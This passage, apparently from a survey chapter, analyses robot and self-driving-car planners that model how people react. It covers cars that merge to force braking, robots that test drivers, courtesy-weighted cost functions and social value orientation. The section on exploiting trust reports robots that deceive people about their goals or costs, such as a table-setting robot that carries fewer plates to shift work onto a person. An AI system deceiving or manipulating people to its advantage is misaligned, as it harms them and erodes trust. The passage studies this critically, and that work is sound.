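The resulting car performed manoeuvres that nobody had explicitly programmed. It merged in front of a driver to make her slow down, or to reach its own goal faster. It blocked two lanes so that she would move to a third. At an intersection, it backed up slightly so that she would go first. In a poster by Sadigh and colleagues, a car that treats the human driver as a moving obstacle merges behind her, while one that plans on her reaction merges ahead, predicting that she will brake.

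The group then tested whether real people would react as predicted. Ten people, each with at least two years' driving experience, drove in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the robot's cost function resembled the one learned from the human driver, so the robot tried to go fast and avoid collisions. In the experimental conditions, the researchers added a term to the robot's cost function to produce a particular effect on the participant. To make participants slow down, for example, they added the square of the participant's speed.

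| Effect the researchers asked for | What the robot did | What participants did, compared with the control condition |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Merged in front of them | Drove significantly slower: F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| Move left or right | Occupied two lanes | Moved significantly further to the intended side: F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001 |
| Cross the intersection first | Backed up slightly | Went first significantly more often: χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

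Test statistics as large as these F and χ² values are very unlikely to arise by chance, but they do not measure the size of the effects. The data cover well over a hundred drives, but only ten people did the driving. Participants moved in the intended direction but did not match the planner's simulated driver.

The user study shows that a robot can steer people's behaviour, but not that a robot with ordinary goals will, because the researchers explicitly asked for these effects. Evidence that it will comes from the simulations, where a car whose only goal was to reach its destination quickly merged in front of a simulated driver. The reported results cover the participants' speed, position and order of crossing, but not how much the manoeuvres disadvantaged them. We can guess that people who had to slow down were worse off and that people who went first at the intersection were not. The planner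 was the same in both cases except for the added term.

### Testing a driver to learn about her

Drivers differ, and a cost function learned from one of them will be wrong for many others. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, extended the 2016 work with a robot that finds out what kind of driver it has met. The robot assigns a probability b(θ) to each possible set of cost parameters θ and updates it after each thing the driver does:

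b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(u_H | x, u_R, θ)

The robot's cost function also rewards it for reducing its uncertainty about θ, so the robot favors actions that different kinds of drivers would respond to differently.

Suppose the robot thinks the driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted. If it stays in its lane, neither kind of driver will brake, so the robot learns nothing about which kind she is. If it edges towards her, an attentive driver brakes nine times in ten and a distracted one brakes one time in ten (these figures are invented). If she brakes, the probability that she is attentive rises from 50% to 90%, and the robot's uncertainty, measured as entropy, falls from 1 bit to 0.47.

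The simulated cars found several ways to test a human driver. They inched forward at intersections, nudged into the next lane and braked slightly in front of the driver. These tests identified driving style and attention significantly better than passive watching, and the 2018 paper reports that they also made the robot more efficient.

Here the robot gets its information by burdening the driver with a test, and its cost function leaves out that burden too. She may benefit, since a robot that discovers she is distracted can keep away from her, but it will do so only to the extent that a collision would be bad for the robot.

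### Exploiting a person's trust

A robot can also change what a person does by changing what she believes about it. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, analysed a game in which the robot knows both parties' cost functions, while the person knows only her own and has to infer the robot's from its behaviour. They compared four strategies, each of which is the robot's best one under a different assumption about her:

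- A *Nash* robot acts as if she already knew its cost function, so it never tries to exploit her uncertainty.
- An *optimistic* robot assumes that it can make her believe in any cost function it likes.
- A *Bayesian* robot assumes that she is fully rational and realises that it may be trying to mislead her.
- A *trusting-model* robot assumes that she takes its actions at face value. She learns from them as if they came from a Nash robot.

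Their main example is a robot and a person setting a table. In each of two rounds, either one can bring up to two plates, but they cannot both carry plates at once. Every plate on the table at the end lowers both their costs by 1. Carrying u plates in one round adds θu² to the carrier's cost, where θ is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person. Negative costs are gains. In the version below, the person starts out fairly confident that the robot finds carrying easy.

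| Robot's strategy | Plates the robot brings | Plates she brings | Robot's cost | Her cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | −2.4 | −4 |
| Optimistic (if she believes it) | 0, then 0 | 2, then 2 | −4 | −2 |
| Bayesian | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | −2.4 | −4 |
| Trusting-model | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | −2.8 | −2 |

Carrying a second plate in the same round benefits the robot by 1 but raises its effort from θ to 4θ, so an honest robot brings two plates whenever θ is below 1/3. This robot's θ is 0.2, but it brings only one. The trusting person concludes that its θ is above 1/3, expects little more from it, and brings two plates herself in the second round. The deception leaves the robot 0.4 better off and the person 2 worse off, and the table ends up with three plates instead of four.

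In this version, a person who knows that the robot may be misleading her is not fooled, because she starts out confident that carrying is easy for it and one missing plate isn't enough to change her mind. But if she starts out thinking every θ between 0 and 1.5 is equally likely, she ends up carrying two plates even if she is fully rational, and does no better than the trusting person.

Once the planner could predict how she would interpret the robot's actions, misleading her became the plan that best met the robot's objective, even though nobody had programmed it to deceive. The mechanism is the same as in the lane merge, except that the robot now influences her through her beliefs.

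The same strategy had a better outcome in Losey and Sadigh's simulations of a robot and a person pushing a table. Both wanted to get the table to its goal within ten seconds with little effort. The robot began by pulling the table away from the goal. The simulated person took this as a sign that the robot disliked effort and did more of the pushing. Both did better overall than with the Nash and optimistic strategies, probably because the robot disliked effort much more than the person initially thought, so the pull conveyed something true. When simulated people did not learn from the robot's actions, the pull was wasted effort, and the simpler strategies could do better.

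Losey and Sadigh also ran an experiment with ten volunteers aged 18 to 29, who used a keyboard to balance a simulated pole on a cart. Both the volunteer and the robot had the goal of keeping the pole upright, but the robot was also supposed to get the volunteer more involved. In five trials, the robot helped throughout. In another five, it followed a simple rule inspired by the trusting model and pushed the pole off balance at the start.

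The volunteers worked significantly more in the second set of trials, and the pole stayed upright for significantly less time. They rated their understanding of the two robots about equally, at 5.45 and 5.05 out of 7. But their agreement that the robot wanted the pole upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45, although the robot did have that goal. People can apparently be misled about a robot's goal without feeling confused. Since the researchers wrote the rule by hand, the experiment is better evidence of people's susceptibility than of what a planner would come up with.

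The volunteers did more work for a worse result, but whether they lost out depends on which effects we count. Losey and Sadigh have in mind uses such as rehabilitation, where robots often help too much and a patient may benefit from doing more of the exercise.

### Influence that helps

The handover robot planned for people's short-sighted choice of grasp in order to help them. Dragan explains that its cost function was the person's physical discomfort in both taking the object and putting it down.

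Suppose the robot hands her a mug to put on a shelf, and she takes whichever grasp is easiest at the handover. With invented numbers, that grasp causes her 1 unit of discomfort at the handover and 6 at the shelf, for a total of 7, although another grasp would have caused 3 and then 1. If the robot turns the mug, the easiest grasp might cause 2 at the handover and 1 at the shelf, for a total of 3. Turning the mug makes the handover slightly less comfortable but leaves her better off overall.

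Like the merging car, this robot solves a leader-follower problem and exploits a predictable feature of how people choose. The two differ in whose costs they minimise. If C_R consists of the person's costs, the part of the gradient that runs through her reaction pushes the robot towards reactions that are good for her.

People on the road constantly influence one another. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, a virtual-reality study of drivers and robot cars at intersections, quotes a description of driving as "the presentation of action, a request for reaction". A robot can also make such requests explicitly. *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (2018) describes a mobile robot that plans its movements together with touch signals to a person, using a model of how she will react to both. The researchers assume that people are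 cooperative and will not deliberately get in the robot's way. They consider this reasonable in offices, homes, hospitals and warehouses.

In a later overview, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh argued that cars that plan on their influence are more assertive, more efficient and "in many settings safer". She also described influence on a larger scale, in which some self-driving cars take a longer route, relieving the busiest road and changing which routes human drivers prefer. In simulations, average delay was four times lower in the best outcome with such altruistic cars than in the worst outcome with selfish ones. This compares a best case with a worst case, so it overstates what a city could expect. Passengers who take the longer route are also worse off, and Sadigh suggests compensating them through prices.

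A robot that gives up its influence can also leave people worse off. The 2018 driving paper calls cars that treat people as obstacles "physically safe" but "defensive and opaque". In the lane merge, the driver loses 1 less if the robot merges behind her instead of leaving a wide gap. But if three drivers behind the robot each lose 2 while it waits, they lose 6 in total. The two-party table leaves those drivers out, so it makes waiting look better than it is.

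### Separating influence from harm

Influence changes what the person does, whereas harm leaves her worse off. To tell them apart, a designer can compare her cost with her cost in a reference case stated in advance:

change in her cost = C_H(with the robot's action) − C_H(in the reference case)

If the result is positive, the robot has harmed her. With an empty road as the reference, where she would hold her speed at a cost of 0, the lane merge gives these results:

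| Robot's action | Does she change what she does? | Change in her cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in close | Yes, she brakes | +6 |
| Cut in with a wide gap | No | +1 |
| Merge behind | No | 0 |
| Make room | No | −3 |

The wide gap harms her a little without influencing her, while the handover robot influenced people and spared them discomfort. A rule against influence would therefore allow the wide gap but forbid the helpful handover. It would also forbid a car from backing up to let someone go first.

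The test allows some manipulation, as the trust experiments show. In the plate example, the robot's deception leaves the person worse off than if she had known its cost function, so it fails the test. In the table-pushing simulation, a manoeuvre designed to shift the person's beliefs left both parties better off, so it passes. Someone who thinks robots should not manipulate people even for their own good will want a separate rule against it.

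Her cost function also has to capture more for this test than for prediction. None of the five features in the 2016 driver model measures how hard she has to brake. Such a model can predict her braking well enough for the robot to merge but still miss much of what makes sudden braking unpleasant.

Collecting more recordings would not necessarily fix this. IRL learns her costs from her choices, which depend only on how her options compare once the robot has acted. Adding 1,000 to both of her costs for a close cut-in would not change her behaviour, even if she were only noisily rational. The designer therefore cannot tell from recordings of her reactions to close cut-ins whether her cost is 6 or 1,006, and would have to find out another way, such as by asking drivers.

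## Charging the robot for the inconvenience it causes

The robot in the lane merge cuts in close because its cost function leaves out the driver's loss. Sun and colleagues proposed putting that loss in. Their robot still leads and still plans on the driver's best response, but it now minimises

C_R + λ · max(0, C_H − C_H^ref)

Here C_R is the cost function of a selfish robot, C_H is the driver's cost once she has responded to the robot's plan, and C_H^ref is her cost in the reference case. The *courtesy term*, everything after λ, is the increase in her cost above the reference case, or zero if there is no increase. The *courtesy weight*, λ, is the amount each unit of that increase adds to the robot's cost. The robot is selfish when λ is 0, and counts a unit of her loss as much as a unit of its own when λ is 1.

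### Three reference cases and a cut-off

Sun and colleagues calculate the reference cost in three ways. Each starts from the current situation, x, and assumes that the driver minimizes their own cost.

- **Robot absent:** the minimum of C_H(x, U_H) over her plans. She has the road without the robot. Sun and colleagues call this a very generous standard, since in reality the robot is there.
- **Robot wholly helpful:** the minimum of C_H(x, U_R, U_H) over her plans and the robot's. The robot acts as if it existed only to serve her, for example by braking so that she can change lane in front of it.
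- **Robot continuing as before:** the minimum of C_H(x, U_R^prev, U_H) over her plans, where U_R^prev repeats the robot's last control. Sun and colleagues suggest this as a fairer standard when the robot has a passenger whose needs also count.

The cut-off at zero means the robot is penalized for leaving her worse off than the reference case but not rewarded for leaving her better off. Sun and colleagues justify this with Tversky and Kahneman's prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. A courteous robot should therefore give more weight to avoiding extra inconvenience than to providing extra convenience.

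Loss aversion is a reason to give gains less weight than losses, but the courtesy term's cut-off ignores gains entirely. The theory also doesn't specify which reference point a driver uses. She might compare being cut off with what she expected a moment earlier, or with what a polite human would have done, and neither is among the three cases. Sun and colleagues present the courtesy term as a way to account for human irrationality, but their planner still models the driver as responding perfectly rationally, and loss aversion affects only how the robot values the result.

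### The courtesy weight in the lane merge

In this table, the driver gives her best response to each option. The reference case is the road without the robot, where her cost is 0.

| Robot's action | Robot's own cost | Her cost | Courtesy term | Total at λ = 0.2 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in close | 1 | 6 | 6 | **2.2** | 7 | 19 |
| Cut in with a wide gap | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3.2 | **4** | 6 |
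| Merge behind | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | **5** |
| Make room | 6 | −3 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The robot loses 2 by leaving a wide gap instead of cutting in close, but this spares the driver 5, so the robot does it once λ exceeds 2/5, or 0.4. If the robot merges behind her, it loses another 2 and spares her only 1 more, so it does that only once λ exceeds 2. The robot never makes room, however high λ is, because it would lose 1 more than by merging behind and get no credit for her gain of 3.

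If loss aversion were milder, with gains counting half as much as losses, the total for making room would instead be 6 − 1.5λ. The robot would switch from the wide gap to making room at λ = 1.2, and would never merge behind.

With continuous controls, the robot's behaviour changes gradually instead of jumping. In the small braking problem from the previous section, the robot moves a distance a into her lane, she brakes by a/2, and her cost comes to a²/2. Her cost on an empty road is 0, so the courteous robot minimises

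(2 − a)² + a²/2 + λ · a²/2

and stops at a = 4/(3 + λ). Raising λ from 0 to 1 moves it back from 1.33 to 1, which costs the robot 0.17 and spares her 0.39. Raising λ to 3 moves it back to 0.67, which costs the robot another 0.50 and spares her only 0.28. The first bit of courtesy is nearly free because the selfish robot had stopped at the point where moving slightly either way made almost no difference to its own cost.

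The courtesy term adds little to the calculation of the gradient. When her cost is above the reference, the slope of the courtesy term is

dC_H/du_R = ∂C_H/∂u_R + (∂C_H/∂u_H) · (du_H*/du_R) = ∂C_H/∂u_R

The part of the derivative that comes from her reaction is zero because ∂C_H/∂u_H is zero at her best response. She has already adjusted her braking to suit herself, so a slight further adjustment makes no difference to her. The planner needs to know how her braking responds to the robot's action only to compute the robot's own cost.

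Sun and colleagues approximate the robot's best plan by alternating best responses, which can settle on a worse plan. Suppose the courtesy weight λ is 0.45 and the search starts with a close cut-in, which makes the human driver brake. With her braking fixed, the robot's total cost is 3.7 for the close cut-in and 3.8 for a wide gap, so the search stops there. But if the robot left a wide gap, she would hold her speed and its total cost would be only 3.45. In this example, a search that starts from the close cut-in can get stuck this way until λ passes 0.5, so the robot may behave less courteously than λ implies.

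### What the reference case changes

Write h for the driver's cost under one of the robot's options and K for her cost in the reference case. K depends on where the cars are, what she wants and, if the reference is the robot continuing as before, what the robot did last. It doesn't depend on which option the robot is about to choose. When the planner compares two options, a and b, there are only a few possibilities:

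- If both leave her worse off than K, the courtesy terms differ by (h_a − K) − (h_b − K) = h_a − h_b, and K drops out.
- If neither leaves her worse off than K, both terms are zero and the robot chooses whichever option it prefers.
- If only option a leaves her worse off than K, the difference is h_a − K, and K matters.

The reference case therefore changes the robot's choice only by determining which options fall below the cut-off.

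With the wholly helpful reference, none of them do. K is then the lowest cost she could have under any plan of the robot's, so h − K is never negative and the "max" has no effect. The robot minimises

C_R + λ · (C_H − K) = (C_R + λ · C_H) − λK

and since λK is the same for every option, it behaves exactly as if the designer had simply added λ times her cost to its own.

In the lane merge, her best possible cost is −3. The courtesy terms become 9, 4, 3 and 0. At λ = 1, the totals are 10, 7, 8 and 6, so the robot makes room. The next table gives the values of λ at which it chooses each option. In the last row, the robot is already crowding her slightly, and carrying on would cost her 1 (an invented figure).

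| Reference case | Her cost in it | Cut in close | Wide gap | Merge behind | Make room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot wholly helpful | −3 | Below 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.75 | Never | Above 0.75 |
| Robot absent | 0 | Below 0.4 | 0.4 to 2 | Above 2 | Never |
| Robot continuing as before | 1 | Below 0.4 | Above 0.4 | Never | Never |

The threshold is 0.4 in every row because neither the close cut-in nor the wide gap leaves her better off than any of these references. The reference also limits how considerate the robot can become. If her cost from carrying on as before is 6 or more, the courtesy term is zero for all four options, and the robot cuts in close even when λ is very large.

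A weakness of the continuing-as-before reference is that the robot's own conduct can raise K. Once the robot has started to drift into her lane, it compares its next plan with a world in which it keeps drifting and she has to brake anyway. The planner should have penalized the drift when it first considered it, but Sun and colleagues' simulated car planned only one second ahead, so it could have missed inconvenience that came later. All three references also start from her current speed and position, so if the robot has already made her brake, the lost time no longer counts and the robot has no reason to make up for it.

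### Is it too conservative to add her cost?

Sun and colleagues considered using the driver's cost itself as the courtesy term. They decided against it because the robot would be penalized for any cost she incurred, including costs it had not caused, and they thought this might make it too conservative. But one of their three reference cases produces the same rule, so the objection, if it holds, applies to that case too.

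It also matters little that the robot's total includes costs it didn't cause. If a traffic jam adds 10 to her cost whatever the robot does, it adds 10λ to the total for every option, and their ranking stays the same. The jam can change the ranking when cost grows faster than the loss itself, as with the squared speed term in Sun and colleagues' cost function. If the jam has already slowed her by 10 units, losing one more raises that term by 21 (from 100 to 121), whereas losing one unit from full speed raises it by only 1. The robot will therefore be more careful around a driver who is already delayed. The courtesy term has this property too, because subtracting a reference cost of 100 still leaves an increase of 21.

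The two rules differ over costs that the robot did not cause but could reduce. At λ = 1, the robot that adds the driver's cost makes room for her, at a cost to itself of 6. With the robot-absent reference, it leaves a wide gap at a cost of 3. Under the simpler rule, the robot's passenger is therefore 3 worse off and the driver 4 better off. The passenger might object to being made worse off as a favour to strangers, and the cut-off is a defensible way to prevent that. But a designer worried about the robot being too generous could also lower λ.

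The cut-off can even make a robot more cautious. Suppose the planner averages over a driver's possible reactions. Slowing down to let her in would help her by 4 half the time, and would confuse her and set her back by 2 the other half. On average she gains 1. A robot that adds her cost to its own would count this in favour of slowing down. With the robot-absent reference, the courtesy term ignores the gains and adds an expected penalty of 1 for the harm, so the robot may decide not to slow down.

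### Merges, turns and a blocked road in simulation

Sun and colleagues tested courteous cars on simulated roads at one-tenth scale, with a speed limit of one metre per second. In the first merge, both cars started at 0.85 metres per second. The selfish robot cut in with a small gap, and the driver had to brake. As λ increased, the robot left a larger gap, until she could keep her speed. When both cars started at 0.9 metres per second, the selfish robot accelerated to get in front of her, while a courteous one slowed down and merged behind. In another scene, the robot had to turn left across an oncoming driver's path. The selfish robot turned at once and forced her to brake, while the courteous robot waited in the middle of the intersection until she had passed.

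In these scenes, the driver wanted only to keep her speed, so the most that even a wholly helpful robot could do for her was stay out of her way. All three references therefore gave the same cost, the lowest she could have, and the cut-off had no effect. This means the courteous cars were minimising their own cost plus λ times hers. Sun and colleagues present the cars' behaviour as desirable, which is further evidence against the claim that this rule is too conservative.

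The choice of reference changed what the courteous robot did when the driver wanted to turn right and the robot was coming from her left, going straight. If the robot had been absent or wholly helpful, she could have turned immediately, so with either of those references the robot braked and let her go first. If it had continued at the same speed, she would have had to slow down. With that reference, the robot went first, because keeping its speed made her no worse off than the reference.

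An example with invented numbers shows why a higher λ would not help. Suppose waiting costs the driver 4 and braking for her costs the robot 3. If the reference is a road without the robot, her reference cost is 0, and the robot yields once λ exceeds 3/4. If the reference is the robot continuing as before, her reference cost is already 4, so going first adds nothing to the robot's total and it never yields, whatever the value of λ. The choice of reference in effect gives one party the right of way. Traffic law often settles who has priority at a junction, but none of the three references depends on it.

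In the last scene, an obstacle blocks the robot's lane on a two-way road, and the robot has to use the oncoming driver's lane to get past. The selfish robot went first and made her brake, while the courteous one waited. In the same scene, once λ was high enough, the robot backed up to block a third car. Sun and colleagues used the wholly helpful reference here, under which the robot is responsible for any delay it could have prevented, even one caused by somebody else. The third car might have got in her way even without the robot, and under the robot-absent reference the robot would not have been penalized for that. The cost function did not include the third car's occupants.

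The simulated driver follows the same best-response model that the planner uses to predict her, so these scenes show the behaviour the cost function produces, not how people would react to it. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) point out in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* that researchers mostly evaluate such planners without human drivers, and that simple models of drivers as optimisers are known to misrepresent how people drive.

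### Are human drivers courteous?

Sun and colleagues also tested whether their courtesy term describes how people already drive. They used IRL on 100 of their 153 recorded lane changes to learn two cost functions, one with only the four selfish terms from the first section and one with the courtesy term as well. They then used each cost function to plan paths for the remaining 53 lane changes and compared those paths with the ones people drove.

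Adding the courtesy term to the cost function produced paths that were significantly closer to the recorded ones and left more space in front of the driver behind. In the example Sun and colleagues illustrate, the courteous car merged along a much smoother curve than the selfish one.

An extra feature gives the model another number to adjust, so it should fit the 100 training examples at least as well. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the training result only as a sanity check. The result for the other 53 is stronger evidence, because a useless feature would not normally improve predictions for lane changes outside the training set. The courtesy term therefore seems to capture something that the selfish features miss, though it is less clear that this is courtesy.

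One reason for doubt is that the other weights changed a lot when the courtesy term was added. Both cost functions fix the weight on distance to the target lane at 1.

| Feature | Weight without courtesy | Weight with courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation from the speed limit | 20,800 | 196 |
| Jerk | 580 | 67,000 |
| Steering rate | 391 | 236 |
| Closeness to other cars | 4.37 | 6.53 |
| Courtesy term | None | 98,900 |

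The weight on keeping to the speed limit fell by a factor of about 106, and the weight on jerk rose by a factor of about 116. These two changes will make the car merge more gently with or without a courtesy term. To separate their effect from that of courtesy, researchers could remove the courtesy term while keeping the other new weights, or give the selfish model a different extra feature. The features are in different units, so the courtesy weight of 98,900 is not in itself a sign of great courtesy, and it can't be compared with the thresholds of 0.4 and 2 in the lane merge.

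Another problem is that a driver who changes lanes right in front of a faster car may get hit from behind. Leaving a larger gap therefore protects that driver as well as sparing the driver behind some braking. The selfish model accounts for how close other cars are but not how fast they are approaching, so it could miss much of this danger. The courtesy term would capture it, because the driver behind is also worse off in the same situations. Recordings in which drivers could be inconsiderate without endangering themselves would be a better test of courtesy.

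Other social features can improve predictions too. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) used IRL to model lane changes as a form of communication between drivers. Removing its reward for "inquiry" gave the largest errors in predicted final position for both required and optional lane changes. Determining whether courtesy or communication explains more would require comparing them directly on the same recordings.

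Khakpour and colleagues made a cleaner comparison and found that their selfish game predicted drivers' behaviour slightly better than the version in which everyone minimises the total cost. They calibrated the two separately, with the same cost terms and solver, so neither used parameters tuned for the other. Minimising the total corresponds to adding everyone else's costs to one's own at λ = 1, so the result counts against drivers caring about others as much as themselves, but drivers may still care somewhat.

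Three of the four researchers behind the 2018 courtesy term returned to the question with a new definition. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, model the other driver as noisily rational and measure how far the robot shifts the probabilities of her actions from what they would be without it. Their measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical:

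D = Σ P(U_H without the robot) · log [P(U_H without the robot) / P(U_H with the robot)]

D measures influence rather than harm. In the lane merge, the driver's cost is 3 higher if she brakes than if she holds her speed, whether the robot leaves a wide gap, merges behind or makes room. If the difference is also 3 on an empty road, her probability of braking is the same in all three cases as on the empty road, and D is zero. The wide gap then counts as perfectly courteous, although it gives her a cost of 1.

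Wang and colleagues studied 219 pairs of cars at three roundabouts, with one car entering and the other already inside. They estimated each driver's changing mix of egoism, courtesy and "confidence" (a preference for making the other driver's behaviour predictable). At an American roundabout with stop signs, courtesy was the dominant motive 49% of the time for entering drivers and 43% of the time for those inside. At the two roundabouts with yield signs, the figure for entering drivers was 31% in the United States and 14.4% in Germany.

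Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the countries to culture, but the layout or the traffic could also explain it, and they had only 25 pairs from the American roundabout with yield signs and 26 from the German one. The high figure at the stop signs is also ambiguous, because their method inferred courtesy when an entering car almost came to a halt, and drivers have to stop there by law.

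They also checked how well each motive predicted the recorded movements up to a second ahead. A model of purely courteous drivers had a squared error 0.2% to 4.2% higher than a model of purely egoistic ones for entering cars, and up to 10.7% higher for cars inside. A mixture of motives estimated for each driver reduced the error by 7% to 19% for entering cars but by less than 4% for cars inside, and much of this benefit came from learning about the individual. These findings don't contradict the 2018 result, which combined courtesy with selfish costs, but they suggest that no single courtesy weight describes all drivers.

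### Courtesy terms in later planners

Later researchers kept the weighted charge but often changed what it measures. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) considers a human driver following a robot car. It assumes she would drive at the speed limit if nothing were in front of her, and charges the robot for the squared difference between the limit and her actual speed. The robot only has to observe her speed, which is much easier than learning her whole cost function. But this charge misses any discomfort that doesn't slow her down, and a driver who prefers to go below the limit would get help she doesn't want.

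*Courteous MPC for Autonomous Driving with CBF-inspired Risk Assessment* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) adds a measure of risk to the robot's cost function. The measure is the average danger across the worst few per cent of possible outcomes, given uncertainty about a nearby car's position and speed. It must not exceed zero, but lowering it below zero still reduces the robot's cost, so the robot has a reason to leave more space than safety requires. In one scene, a robot on a highway could change lane to let a human driver join from the ramp.

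Zhang and colleagues object to courtesy weights learned from recordings because a robot might follow them badly in unfamiliar conditions. Their own measure avoids this problem, but it covers only the danger of a collision, which the robot shares, so it would not penalize a robot for delaying a driver without endangering anyone. They tested the planner in simulated traffic that included vehicles from the same set of highway recordings Sun and colleagues used.

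Indoor mobile robots have used simpler charges. *Learning Social Heuristics for Human-Aware Path Planning* (2025) adds a weighted social cost to the length of the robot's path, for instance when the robot would cut a queue or pass between two people who are talking. The designer marks some positions as rude, and the researchers assumed that this information was already available. The method has no reference case and doesn't estimate what anyone loses. It works for conventions that everybody recognises, but the charge for pushing in front of someone is the same whether or not they are in a hurry.

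Other planners have dropped the charge or the reference case. *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions* (2024) uses an "inconvenience budget", which limits inconvenience instead of charging for it. *Learn2Drive* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2025) uses social value orientation to weight the following driver's outcome directly. There is still no standard way to calculate courtesy, and *EditFollower* (2024), a car-following model with an adjustable level of courtesy, leaves other methods to future work.

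The robot-absent reference has also spread from single manoeuvres to whole journeys. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, simulated self-driving cars that learn which routes to take through a city. Each car's cost was its own travel time plus a weight, β, times the delay it caused:

cost = own travel time + β · Σ (each other vehicle's travel time with the car − its travel time without the car)

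To find the delay the car caused, they reran the day's traffic without it and kept everyone else's routes the same. There is no cut-off, so the derivation above applies here too. With the other vehicles' routes fixed, their travel times without the car don't depend on which route it took. This reference therefore cancels out, and the car's best route is the one it would choose if it added β times everyone else's travel time to its own. The subtraction can still help the car learn, because it separates the delay the car caused from other causes of bad traffic that day.

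Psarou and colleagues simulated 1,035 vehicles in the German city of Ingolstadt. When 40% were self-driving and selfish, human drivers' journeys took 1.7% longer than when all drivers were human. With β at 0.1, the increase was 1.1%. This did not slow the self-driving cars, whose journeys were 3.79% shorter than before, compared with 3.74% when they were selfish. That difference is far smaller than the variation between runs, although they found the same pattern in a second road network.

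Doubling β to 0.2 helped human drivers by only another 0.1 percentage points, left the self-driving cars 1.3 points worse off and slowed traffic as a whole. This is odd, because raising β towards 1 should bring each car's aim closer to what is best for everyone. At β = 1, the quantity each car minimises would equal the total travel time of all vehicles, apart from a constant. The most likely explanation is that about 400 cars, each learning independently, failed to find good routes under the larger charge. Designers therefore cannot assume that raising the courtesy weight will make robots more considerate in practice.

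Calculating the charge for every self-driving car took about 4.1 million extra simulations, so Psarou and colleagues tried charging only the cars whose route choices most affected total travel time. Charging the top 40% kept about two thirds of the benefit to human drivers and required about 40% fewer extra simulations, even counting those needed to identify the cars. When they charged only the top 10%, those cars' journeys became 0.18% longer than before self-driving cars arrived, while the uncharged self-driving cars' journeys became 4.21% shorter. Owners who could choose would therefore have a reason to pick the selfish, uncharged setting.

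## Weighting the other person's outcome against the robot's own

When the reference case is a road without the robot, a courteous robot never makes room for the driver in the lane merge, because the courtesy term does not reward it for leaving her better off. Weighting her outcome by social value orientation (SVO) adds that reward. SVO is a measure from social psychology of how much weight a person puts on someone else's outcome. Roboticists use it both to predict what drivers will do and to set how considerate a robot should be.

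### An angle from social psychology

Psychologists study SVO by having people divide rewards between themselves and someone else. Suppose a person can take 10 points and leave the other with nothing, or take 8 and give the other 8 (invented figures). Anyone who picks the second option gives up 2 points so that the other person can have 8, and must therefore value the other's points at a quarter of their own or more. Poots (2024), in *RACE-SM*, traces the idea of expressing this preference as an angle to a model that Griesinger and Livingston proposed in 1973. With φ for the angle, the person minimises

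cos φ · (own cost) + sin φ · (other's cost)

Papers that use rewards maximise the same expression. Schwarting and colleagues name four reference points on this scale. The last column of the table below shows what a robot with each angle would do in the lane merge if the driver makes her usual selfish best response.

| Orientation | Angle φ | Weight on own cost | Weight on other's cost | Robot's choice |
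|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 90° | 0 | 1 | Make room |
| Prosocial | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | Make room |
| Egoistic | 0° | 1 | 0 | Cut in close |
| Competitive | −45° | 0.71 | −0.71 | Cut in close |

Below 90 degrees, the choice depends only on the ratio of the two weights, tan φ, which plays the same role as the courtesy weight λ. The robot switches from cutting in close to leaving a wide gap when tan φ passes 0.4, at about 22 degrees. It switches to making room when tan φ passes 0.75, at about 37 degrees, and it never merges behind her. The courtesy term gave the same thresholds with the wholly helpful reference, because both rules amount to adding a multiple of her cost to the robot's own.

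Giving the robot credit for helping the other person can leave its own passenger worse off. A prosocial robot makes room at costs of 6 to itself and −3 to the other person, because the total of 3 is lower than the total of 4 from a wide gap, where the costs are 3 and 1. The wide gap divides the costs far more evenly. Schwarting and colleagues mention that prosocial people also tend to reduce differences between their own outcome and the other person's, but a weighted sum of the two outcomes cannot represent that preference.

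### What the angle leaves the designer to decide

An angle of 45 degrees means equal concern for both parties only if their costs are on comparable scales. Doubling all of the driver's costs would not change any of her choices, but the robot would switch at about 11 and 21 degrees instead of 22 and 37. A robot set to 30 degrees would then make room for her instead of leaving a wide gap. We cannot determine the scale from recordings of her driving, for the same reason that we cannot tell from them whether being cut off costs her 6 or 1,006.

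In Poots's simulated merges, the robot's utility rises by 1/13 for each metre per second of its own speed, and the other drivers' utility falls by 8/13 for each metre per second that the robot is slower than the vehicle behind it. A prosocial robot in this simulation gives the two utilities equal weight, but Poots set their relative scale by hand.

The formula also covers only two people, so a designer has to decide how to combine the costs of several. Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, add up the outcomes of the other vehicles, giving less weight to human drivers who are further away. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario*, average over the adjacent vehicles. Suppose a prosocial robot used the average in the lane merge, with two more cars nearby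 that its choice doesn't affect. The driver's cost of 6 for a close cut-in, averaged with zeros for the other two cars, would count as only 2, so the robot would cut her off, as it would at any angle up to about 50 degrees.

### Estimating a driver's angle from her driving

Schwarting and colleagues infer a driver's orientation from how she moves. They treat the drivers as equal players, each minimising a weighted sum of costs learned by IRL, and solve for a Nash equilibrium. For each candidate angle, the software predicts the path that a driver with that angle would take. The closer the prediction is to the driver's actual path, the more probable that angle becomes. The planner uses the most likely angle to predict what she will do next, and updates it as she drives.

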